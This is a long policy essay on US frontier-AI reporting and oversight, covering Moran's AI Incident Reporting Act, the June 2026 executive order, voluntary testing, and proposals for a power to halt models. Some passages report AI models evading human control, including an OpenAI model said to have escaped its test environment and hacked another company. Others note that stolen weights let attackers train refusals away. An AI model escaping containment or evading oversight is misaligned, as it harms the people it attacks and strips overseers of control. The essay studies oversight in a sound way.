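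The White House has begun to build a reporting channel outside Commerce. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a presidential task force in October 2026 gave Emil Michael, an under secretary in the War Department, the job of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. If Congress later placed a clearinghouse in Commerce, developers could face overlapping demands from two federal offices, which is the confusion that a single office is supposed to prevent.

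### What rivals and outside experts would see

O'Brien and colleagues focus on getting reports to government, while *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) addresses who else should see them. It proposes that only officials receive details of how a developer builds and uses its models, including the architecture, data and methods of current and upcoming training runs. Officials, other developers and independent experts would all receive evidence of dangerous abilities, test results, records of accidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards.

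To encourage participation and prevent free riding, a developer would receive information from the clearinghouse only if it contributed its own. Independent experts would have to show that they can keep secrets, and would advise officials on what to ask for. To protect reputations, officials could remove the developer's name before passing a report on, although readers might guess it from the tests described.

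The two proposals differ on trade secrets. O'Brien and colleagues would keep training methods out of reports, whereas Kolt and colleagues would send them to the government. Three of the ten people who wrote the second proposal worked at Google DeepMind at the time, so the group understood what it was asking companies to give up. A report without training methods is probably enough for an urgent warning, since a health agency needs to know what a model can do more than how its developer trained it. Training methods help the government estimate how soon rivals will catch up. Defenders have less time if an ability came from a cheap technique that anyone could copy than if it took an enormous training run.

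Sharing evidence of a new danger with rivals lets them test their own models for it, but it also carries a risk, because they learn that the ability is achievable. Kolt and colleagues, for example, propose sharing results on whether a model can guide someone through making a controlled pathogen from start to finish. The clearinghouse could get much of the benefit by telling other developers which ability to test for and withholding the rest of the evidence.

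Kolt and colleagues also doubt that one office should receive every report, and suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be better recipients in their own fields. Their disagreement with O'Brien and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because O'Brien and colleagues' single office would only collect and sort reports, and specialist agencies would handle most of the response.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

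Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill with a similar core in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report capabilities as well as incidents. They would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce about abilities that could materially help with cyberattacks on important systems, or with chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons, on a scale that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. They would also have to report a model that can speed up or automate AI research. Reportable incidents include theft of model weights, attempts by a model to evade human control, and near misses in which only luck prevented harm.

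A developer would have seven days to report from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has occurred. Commerce would set shorter limits where there is an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. In those cases, Commerce would have 48 hours after receiving the report to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. For less urgent matters, the bill gives Commerce 30 days, but the cross-reference points to follow-up reports, so read literally, the bill sets no deadline for telling Congress about a first report that describes no imminent danger. A press release from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, lists a model that can improve itself among the cases for 48-hour notice, but the bill would require that notice only if the risk were also imminent or continuing.

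Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to set the "capability or other thresholds" that determine which models and developers the law covers. The bill does not mention release, so it could reach models that a company keeps in-house, which is its main advance over the state laws. If Commerce's rule covers every model above a stated level, a new internal model would fall under the law automatically. If the rule names models one by one, a developer could argue that the law does not cover a model Commerce doesn't know about.

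The clause on automated research has a more serious problem. It covers a model only if it has shown this ability "when unprompted". A model that does most of a company's research normally does so because staff have told it to, so the company could claim that it had nothing to report. The duty also applies only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that the development could have serious implications for national security or public safety. Deleting "when unprompted" would fix the first problem, but the company would still judge how significant its own progress was.

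The bill tries to address developers' fears about how officials will use a report. Courts could not admit it as evidence against the company, the public could not obtain it under freedom of information laws, and no government could use it to regulate or penalise the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty. Agencies could still use the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. These provisions could conflict if officials pressed a developer to delay a release because of what it had reported, since the two sides might disagree about whether that counted as regulation or prevention.

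A company that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million for each violation. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a report 30 days late could cost the company $60 million. Commerce could also demand records and summon witnesses to find out whether the company had complied.

The bill covers only the first half of the process in the 2024 proposal. It lets Commerce share reports with other agencies but does not require it to, and it creates no groups of defenders. It also gives outside finders no way to report and does not protect whistleblowers. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also send incident reports to one office, that of a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that any member of the public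 could use that channel, but that employees who did so would have no protection against losing their jobs. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a milder approach, with a voluntary programme and a national database for AI flaws.

Moran's bill has made little progress. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Two California Democrats had signed on by late August, when PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* recorded no votes on the bill. Other AI bills had cleared committee but were also stuck. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. Unless Moran's bill becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce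 it in the next one.

### How far the comparison with software flaws holds

O'Brien and colleagues based their design loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way of handling newly discovered software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately, sometimes through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, so that defenders can start work before attackers learn of it. The manufacturer writes a patch, and the two sides publish the flaw and the patch together. To discourage stalling, the researcher sets a deadline, often 90 days, and publishes the flaw then even if the manufacturer hasn't patched it.

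Unlike most software flaws, a dangerous AI capability may have no patch. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but this doesn't affect the next company's model, so the weaknesses that such models could exploit have to be fixed. This works fairly well for hacking, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can list them for manufacturers to patch. O'Brien and colleagues imagine agencies and a developer spending a year doing this, after which a hostile state builds an equally capable model and achieves very little with it. Biology is much harder, because the human immune system can't be patched like software, and better screening of DNA orders or new vaccines may take far longer than 90 days.

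The head start is also less secure than with a software flaw, which may stay secret until someone else finds it. Rival developers are all trying to build more capable models and will probably reach the same ability whether or not they hear about it. Early notice is therefore more valuable, because the time available is short and better secrecy can't extend it. The clearinghouse would also have to estimate when the next model with that ability will arrive, a task with no close equivalent in ordinary disclosure.

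Outsiders often find software flaws, and their threat to publish puts pressure on the manufacturer. When an AI model is unreleased, the company that discovers a dangerous capability is usually the one that built the model, so there is no outsider to apply that pressure. A legal deadline for reporting would also be useful for this reason, because it would put pressure on the developer.

The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown test the comparison in a case where disclosure was unusually difficult. Both arose from the way processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next, and could let one program read another's secrets. Between them they affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. Software updates could reduce the danger, but fully removing it required new hardware designs. They resembled a dangerous AI capability more than an ordinary flaw in that several rivals had the same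 problem and none had a complete fix.

Google researchers told the chipmakers about the flaws in their processors in June 2017. A group of companies worked on fixes in secret for seven months, until the story leaked in January 2018, a few days before the planned announcement. US officials learned of the flaws from the news. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had by then told some customers, including Chinese technology companies. Intel explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. Nobody had told the CERT Coordination Center either. It first advised the public to replace the affected processors, but soon changed its advice to installing updates.

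Intel's explanation follows the logic of incident reporting, in which a company has nothing to tell the government until someone does harm. The episode is good evidence that custom alone will not lead companies to inform officials, even when a flaw affects the government's own computers. It also shows the problem with leaving out a coordinator that the public will turn to for advice. O'Brien and colleagues cite the same centre as a model for a clearinghouse outside government.

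The episode is weaker evidence that early notice would have changed the outcome. The companies kept the secret for most of the seven months, and no attacks came to light in that time. Officials could have prepared to update federal computers, but they could not have repaired the chips, and each additional recipient would have made a leak more likely. The episode therefore supports telling one office with a small, secure staff more than telling many agencies at once.

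### A biological threshold, day by day

Suppose Congress passes Moran's bill and creates the groups of defenders that O'Brien and colleagues propose, and both are operating by September 2027. On 1 September, biologists testing an unreleased model for its developer find that people with little training can use it to plan most of the work of making a dangerous pathogen. The developer's safety team reviews the results and accepts them on 3 September. The company now "reasonably believes" that it has something to report, so its report is due by 10 September. If the team had asked for three more weeks of tests, the company might have argued that it formed this belief only on 24 September, which would have moved the deadline to 1 October.

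The company files on 10 September. It describes the tests, the results, its safeguards and who can use the model. It should keep the model's answers out of the main report, since they would help an attacker if the report leaked.

On 11 September the clearinghouse confirms that the danger is biological, marks the report "Act" and sends it to the group led by Health and Human Services. The group includes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Homeland Security's office for weapons of mass destruction and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The National Security Council is also notified because so many people could die. Congressional leaders must be notified by 12 September if Commerce considers the risk imminent. Commerce could reasonably decide that it is not, since the weights are secure and the model is still in-house.

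The developer restricts use of the model and tightens security that week, and the clearinghouse asks other developers to run similar tests. Government scientists check the finding, which might take until 25 October. In November, officials warn the companies that make DNA and start working with them to improve screening. Current screening relies heavily on similarity to known pathogens, so it may miss new designs.

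In their biological example, O'Brien and colleagues suppose that many more people could have a similar tool within six to twelve months, or between March and September 2028 if counted from 1 September. Defenders would have roughly four to ten months after the scientists finished checking. If the company had told the government only when it released the model, on 1 January 2028, the same 45 days of checking would have lasted until 15 February, leaving defenders two weeks in the faster case. These figures assume that agencies move promptly. Even ten months may be too short to develop and produce a new vaccine, but it could be enough to improve screening.

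The public might learn of the finding in January from the model's system card, probably with the details removed. If the developer never released the model, neither the bill nor the 2024 proposal would set a deadline for telling the public.

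## The case for voluntary early access and confidential briefings

Supporters of voluntary cooperation would let the developer's biologists phone officials about the pathogen finding on 1 September, before the company had settled what the results meant. Government scientists could be using the model the next day. If their checks took the same 45 days, they would finish on 17 October, eight days sooner than under Moran's bill. If a legal duty made the company cautious and it delayed its report until 1 October, the voluntary approach would be four weeks faster.

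A reporting duty backed by penalties gives company lawyers a reason to report only what the law requires. A company that cooperates voluntarily can share a suspicion or results from an unfinished test without admitting that it has crossed a legal threshold, and officials can ask about matters a reporting form would not cover. Moran's bill would weaken this objection to mandatory reporting by keeping reports out of court, but companies would still have to judge when they meet its "reasonably believe" standard.

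Early access also lets officials test for risks that a developer can't properly assess or cover in a written report. Most company staff lack security clearance, so they cannot properly test whether a model can derive nuclear secrets, and they don't know which weaknesses in government networks matter most.

The last argument for voluntary access is that it can be set up and changed faster than legislation. The June 2026 executive order gave agencies 60 days to design a system for early access, and they met the deadline, whereas New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor first signed it. Officials who run their own tests can also add one when a new ability appears, without waiting for a legislature to amend a definition. But an arrangement that can be set up this quickly is also easy to end, as Executive Order 14110 was.

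### The testing agreements

The voluntary approach began with the developers' promises of July 2023. The promises that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Crowell's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* notes that the companies agreed to share information with governments, civil society and academics on managing risks.

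Government testing has partly put these promises into practice. Britain set up AISI in 2023, and the leading developers have let it test models before release. In August 2024 the American institute that later became CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested new models from both companies and published their findings.

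CAISI has since completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, some of them unreleased, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training. The agreements cover both classified and unclassified work. Some developers refuse to hand over their weights, so the testers depend on those developers to run the models for them.

Those 40 evaluations are good evidence for the cooperative view, since no federal law required any of them. They are weaker evidence about coverage, because developers decide which models to submit and how long testers get. Developers can most easily leave out models they never intend to release.

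### The June 2026 executive order

The White House planned to sign an order on early access on 21 May but postponed the signing over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The main dispute was over how long the government could have access to a model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

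Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies first develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability and choose a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects classified networks, decides after consulting other officials. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

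The Treasury, the War Department through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA lead this work. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, has only a consulting role, and the order doesn't mention CAISI by name. The order creates an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" led by the Treasury, but that body coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches rather than receiving developers' reports about their models.

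The order is narrower than most proposals for capability notices because its threshold measures only hacking ability. A model that can help design a pathogen, or one that does most of its developer's research, would qualify only if it were also very good at hacking. The 30 days also count back from a planned release to partners, so a company that plans no release has no date to count from. Such a company could still ask for a ruling on a model under development, which is the only way under the order that officials might learn of a purely internal model.

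The length of the window affects how early officials start work. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 September that an unreleased model can hack at an expert level, accepts the result on 3 September and plans to give the model to partners on 15 October. Under the order, the government's access would begin no earlier than 15 September. Moran's bill would require a report by 10 September, but the report would not come with a model to test. The 14 days that some in industry wanted would have moved the start to 1 October. Under the 90-day draft, access could have begun on 17 July, and officials might have found the hacking ability themselves.

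The order gives the government no power to stop a release. It rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing or "preclearance" (official permission to release a model). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the 30 days are a maximum, not a waiting period, so a developer can release its model even if the testers haven't finished.

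Companies may feel more pressure to take part than this suggests. TechTarget calls the order "voluntary on paper" because firms with government contracts may find participation unofficially required. Taking part could also help a developer win customers such as banks and hospitals. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses how much permanent machinery the order creates, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) says it could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. These pressures make the arrangement more reliable than a promise alone, but they are strongest for companies that want federal business. A developer that sells mainly to consumers, or whose leaders dislike the administration, has less reason to cooperate.

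### The unpublished framework

The order left the practical details to a framework due by 1 August. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with industry the next day. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not classified, but the White House has kept it private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

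According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, smaller companies and those that release their models openly mostly had no such chance. On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, wrote to the President asking the administration to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that a framework known only to the largest companies may help them shape the rules in their own favour and entrench their models. It adds that Congress needs to see the framework to write a law.

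A small developer that has not seen the framework may not know whom to contact, how long testing takes or how the government will protect its trade secrets. It also can't tell from its own tests whether its model crosses the capability threshold, because the threshold is classified. Such a company might reasonably wait to come forward, and officials would then not hear from the kind of developer they know least about.

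Secrecy is easier to justify for some parts of the system than for others. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign spies would learn which abilities worry US officials. Neither concern applies to contact details, time limits or the rules on confidentiality. The letter accepts that officials may need to withhold some portions and asks for the standards, requirements and structure. Publishing those would do the government little harm and would remove most of the advantage large firms now have.

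The signatories also fear that the process gives officials the power to restrict public access to a model. The order grants no such power, but outsiders can't check whether participating companies are asked under the framework to accept delays or conditions that aren't in the order.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-off agreement at the White House. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each promised four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works and any problems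 get fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls, and a committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them.

Neither the terms the newspaper quotes nor Duball's summary in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* includes a promise to notify the government. A company that honoured all four layers would collect most of the information in a capability notice and send it to its own board. In this respect the agreement is weaker than the promises of 2023, which at least mentioned sharing information with governments.

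The agreement has no enforcement mechanism either, as Duball notes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions open. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was only a start.

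The administration has answered its critics mostly in general terms. The June order credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. At the September signing, President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch anyone who misused them. He was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

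The complexity argument is a fair objection to a regulator that reads paperwork, but it fits badly with the June order, which is based on the assumption that government specialists can learn something useful from a model in 30 days. Relying on the FBI to catch wrongdoers has the same weakness as incident reporting. The administration soon moved partway towards a reporting duty, when its October task force said that developers must report security incidents, though not capabilities.

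### What a useful briefing contains

Early access takes weeks, and senior officials will never use the model themselves. They rely on a technical briefing, and its value depends heavily on what the developer includes. These briefings are private and leave little public record, so the following example is invented. Suppose the developer of the expert hacking model meets a dozen officials with security clearances on 15 September.

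The company's staff start with the test results. In a trial, the model took control of 12 of 20 simulated corporate networks, or 60 per cent. With so few networks, the true rate on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent. The staff should also explain that the result looks more alarming than it is because the simulated networks had no human defenders, and less alarming than it is because the testers had only a week.

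Officials need to know how many attempts the model had at each task. If a model succeeds at a certain attack once in ten tries, an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. When failed attempts set off no alarm, that figure is more relevant than the 10 per cent success rate for a single try.

The briefing then covers the tools the model can use. A model that might only give a hacker some useful advice in a chat window may carry out a whole attack if it can run programs, search the web and direct copies of itself. The staff should describe the most powerful set-up they tested and say which ones they did not test, because customers or thieves may try those later.

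Officials should next ask what each safeguard is meant to stop. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may hold off ordinary users, but it does not stop a thief who has the weights and can train the refusals away. A briefing that reports how long outside specialists took to get around the safeguards is more informative than one that says only that the model has them.

The developer should state how many people could copy the model's weights, how soon it would notice a theft, and what kind of attacker it could keep out. A company may be safe from criminals but not from a foreign intelligence service. Officials may know that such a service is already trying to break in, and they can tell the company in a confidential meeting. This exchange is one of the best arguments for briefings, because a reporting form only gives information to the government.

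The developer should also set out what it expects to happen next. In this case it plans to let more of its staff use the model, then share it with partners on 15 October, and finish training a stronger successor in December. It thinks a rival will have a similar model within four months. Companies guard these plans closely, but officials need them to work out how much time they have.

Finally, the company should tell officials what it wants them to do. It might ask the NSA to test the model on software that the government uses, and ask CISA to help choose the first partners by 1 October, so that they include operators of power grids and hospitals. Without a specific request, officials may not act on what they learn. If the company only wants to inform them, it should say who will decide about the release and when, so that they know how long they have to object.

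A dated written summary should follow each briefing. Staff on both sides change jobs, and the summary would later show what the company told the government and when. But the developer still chooses what to present and can leave out an embarrassing result without lying. Officials who also have early access to the model can catch some of these omissions by rerunning the tests.

### Which government hears first

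American companies train most of the leading models, but a very capable hacking model also endangers other countries. In September 2026, a public dispute arose over which governments should get access first. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico.

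A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The argument for securing systems first has some force, since a government that learns of a flaw in its own networks will want to fix it before others hear of it.

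AISI lost access to at least one important model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to include more partners. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

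The administration then changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing Washington. The reversal allowed the companies to share their models but did not require them to.

Britain's AISI spent three years building relationships with the developers, then lost access because the US government asked them to stop providing it. Critics often warn that voluntary access depends on a company's continued goodwill, but a foreign institute also needs the continued consent of the developer's home government.

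Making Britain wait for access also wastes expertise. Bloomberg, as Stan notes, describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and its testers might find something that the Americans miss. Both countries use much of the same at-risk software, so when a manufacturer repairs a flaw that British testers found, American systems become safer too. If the Americans used their full 30 days and the British then had another 30, the developer would have to wait two months before giving the model to partners. Under commercial pressure, it would probably cut the British testing short. Testing at the same time would avoid the extra delay but somewhat increase the risk of leaks.

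The European Union has a stronger legal position because developers must notify the Commission whether or not Washington approves. But the notice contains little about what the model can do, while AISI, in the best cases, gets to use the model. A government that wants both notice and access would need a legal right to the notice, and good enough relations with the developer and Washington to get access.

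Allied governments have agreed in principle that they depend on one another. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a diplomatic statement of 10 November, states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. That is a reason to tell allies about a dangerous model, but it doesn't settle whether to tell them on the same day as the US government or a month later.

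## The case for joining notice to a power to halt a model

People who want a legal power to halt models argue that a notice achieves little unless the official who receives it can lawfully delay training or release. Under the June 2026 executive order, government testers who conclude that a model is too dangerous to share cannot stop its developer from giving it to partners. Moran's bill would not give them that power, because it only requires a report.

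The argument has three premises. Officials who learn of a serious danger will act on it. If no law defines what they may do, they will improvise or do nothing. A power that Congress defines in advance will be faster to use and fairer to companies. If these premises hold, the duty to report and the power to halt belong in the same law.

### Would a defined power work better?

Officials seem willing to act. The Trump administration opposed burdening the industry with rules, yet by late July 2026 it had spent two months restricting some frontier models and selectively releasing others, as Fortune (2026) reported. The best-known cases involved hacking, a danger officials already understood. They are weaker evidence that officials would act against a model that automates research, since such a model may not harm anyone in an obvious way.

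Officials can respond to a notice without halting the model, for example by arranging software repairs against hacking or better DNA screening against pathogens. A notice can therefore achieve a fair amount without a power to halt. Without that power, it achieves less for automated research, because the useful precautions, such as slowing the work or watching the model more closely, all happen inside the company.

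Events that same summer support the claim that officials without a defined power to halt a model will improvise. They used export controls, which closed two Anthropic models to all users for part of June, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". Companies cannot prepare for unstated criteria, and courts cannot easily review decisions based on them.

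It is less clear that a defined power would be faster. Improvised action was quick in these cases, although export controls would do little to stop American staff from using a model inside their own company. Defining a power also takes time. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

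The fairness claim is stronger, because a statute can name the decision-maker, set a standard of evidence and provide an appeal, though it cannot remove the need for judgment. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects decisions to be disputed under any process because the science of assessing AI risk is immature, but still prefers giving the government this power to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

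### Five proposals from 2026

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June, which Khan examined clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology. Anthropic followed eight days later with a framework, summarised by Quartz, that would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a shutdown bill in July, with Moran as co-sponsor, days after news that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked another company.

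In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill they had not yet published. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays what Reuters learned about the bill from Senate aides and others. The most detailed design is ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which covers developers that have begun or completed a training run of at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

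| Proposal | What triggers action | Who decides | Time limit and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Catastrophic risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or AI-accelerated AI research | The government can block or delay deployment; an independent evaluator reviews the developer's tests | Quartz mentions neither |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A mandatory evaluation before release | CAISI evaluates the model but cannot block it | The developer may release the model if CAISI misses a deadline |
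| ARI's blueprint (emergency power) | Present or imminent severe harm | Senior officials named in the law | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court for an extension; normal appeals follow |
| Senate draft | The government judges an advanced model unsafe | The federal government, with the extent of its power unsettled | Challenge in federal court; no time limit reported |
| Lieu's bill | Emergencies, including loss of control | Homeland Security, under rules that CISA writes | Roll Call mentions neither |

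OpenAI's blueprint would guarantee government testing, which the June executive order does not. But as Khan points out, the strength of the requirement depends on CAISI's capacity. If the deadline were six weeks and CAISI needed eight, the developer could release the model before officials knew what it could do.

The proposals differ most in how they would treat an unreleased model that does most of its developer's research. The Senate draft, as reported, would create a power to block a release, but this developer plans none. Lieu's bill applies in emergencies, but the model has stayed within its limits. Anthropic's framework names AI-accelerated research as a danger, so officials could act if "deployment" includes use inside the company.

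ARI's blueprint explicitly counts internal use as deployment. It would also, in effect, require a capability notice, because developers would have to tell the government about a material change in research automation within four business days of discovering it. An emergency order could immediately halt development, internal use or release. If the government asked a court to extend the order, it would remain in force during an expedited case, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period.

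The government might struggle to show "substantial evidence" of imminent severe harm from a model whose research is going well. ARI's partial answer is to require each developer's safety framework to state in advance the conditions for stopping development or deployment. Work stops while the developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Most halts would then come from a rule the developer had already published.

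Like California's law, however, the blueprint would not cover a powerful model trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations, though Anthropic's lower threshold would. ARI wants the regulator to review the 10^26 figure regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

The size of the penalty also matters. Roll Call reports that Lieu's bill would fine a company up to $20 million for each day it ignored a shutdown order. That is about 15 per cent of the daily revenue of a company earning $50 billion a year, so a company that expected to gain more than the fine from its model could afford to pay it.

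### Amodei's essay and the value of a wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the argument further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). He rejects stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that companies need to slow down enough to do it safely. The essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and control over the pace of the frontier. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he says the government should be able to block internal training and deployment as well as releases, through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.

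Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). No safety or security incident prompted the delay, according to the announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse.

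Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considers this a small first step towards a legal speed limit. The law he has in mind would set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it substantially.

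A wait would give officials time for a technical briefing before the model starts speeding up its developer's research. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March 2027 and discovers on 9 March that it can do most of the company's research. Under ARI's rule, the notice would be due by 15 March. A 14-day wait from the end of training would end the same day, leaving officials no time to respond. A 60-day wait would last until 30 April. If officials received the notice on 15 March and took 45 days to check it, as in the earlier biological example, they would have one day left to decide. A 90-day wait would leave them a month.

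The wait would be useless for this purpose if the developer did not have to tell anyone. Embedded evaluators could help because they would already know the model and could brief officials early. But delaying research use would not protect the weights from theft or stop employees from misusing the model, so officials would need other measures against those dangers.

Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has estimated how much time such delays would gain. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only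 two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. These are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the pretraining estimate is slightly too low. Even so, the estimates suggest that restricting how a company uses a finished model gains more time than delaying the start of the next one.

Amodei sees two broader ways to control the pace. One is to limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, and the other is to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds until safety and security catch up. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to both but prefers pauses because they give companies a reason to build safer technology. A new law could let a federal body decide when a pause is justified. Johnson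 calls this body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for CAISI.

Lifland prefers limits on computing power, which officials could enforce using records of computer use, without knowing what any model can do. Amodei's preferred approach depends on a capability notice or an equivalent test, because somebody has to establish that a model has reached the threshold.

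Slowing down would shrink the American lead over Chinese developers if they kept their pace. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and losing two months would use up between a sixth and a third of such a lead. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than the lead allows, so he wants an immediate pause to help negotiate an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate", though he supports Amodei's view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws.

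### Why reporting has to come first

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, argues that governments could lose the ability to halt AI altogether. He assumes only that governments may want to restrain AI later, not that they should now. He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself or substantially help build another model that could.

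The argument is that a government needs to know about a dangerous model before its developer finishes training it, because the model is harder to contain afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide. A small cluster of chips can run the finished model, so officials who wanted to contain it would have to monitor far more computers. They also couldn't be sure of deleting it, because training leaves copies on many machines and nobody has found a way to prove that every copy is gone.

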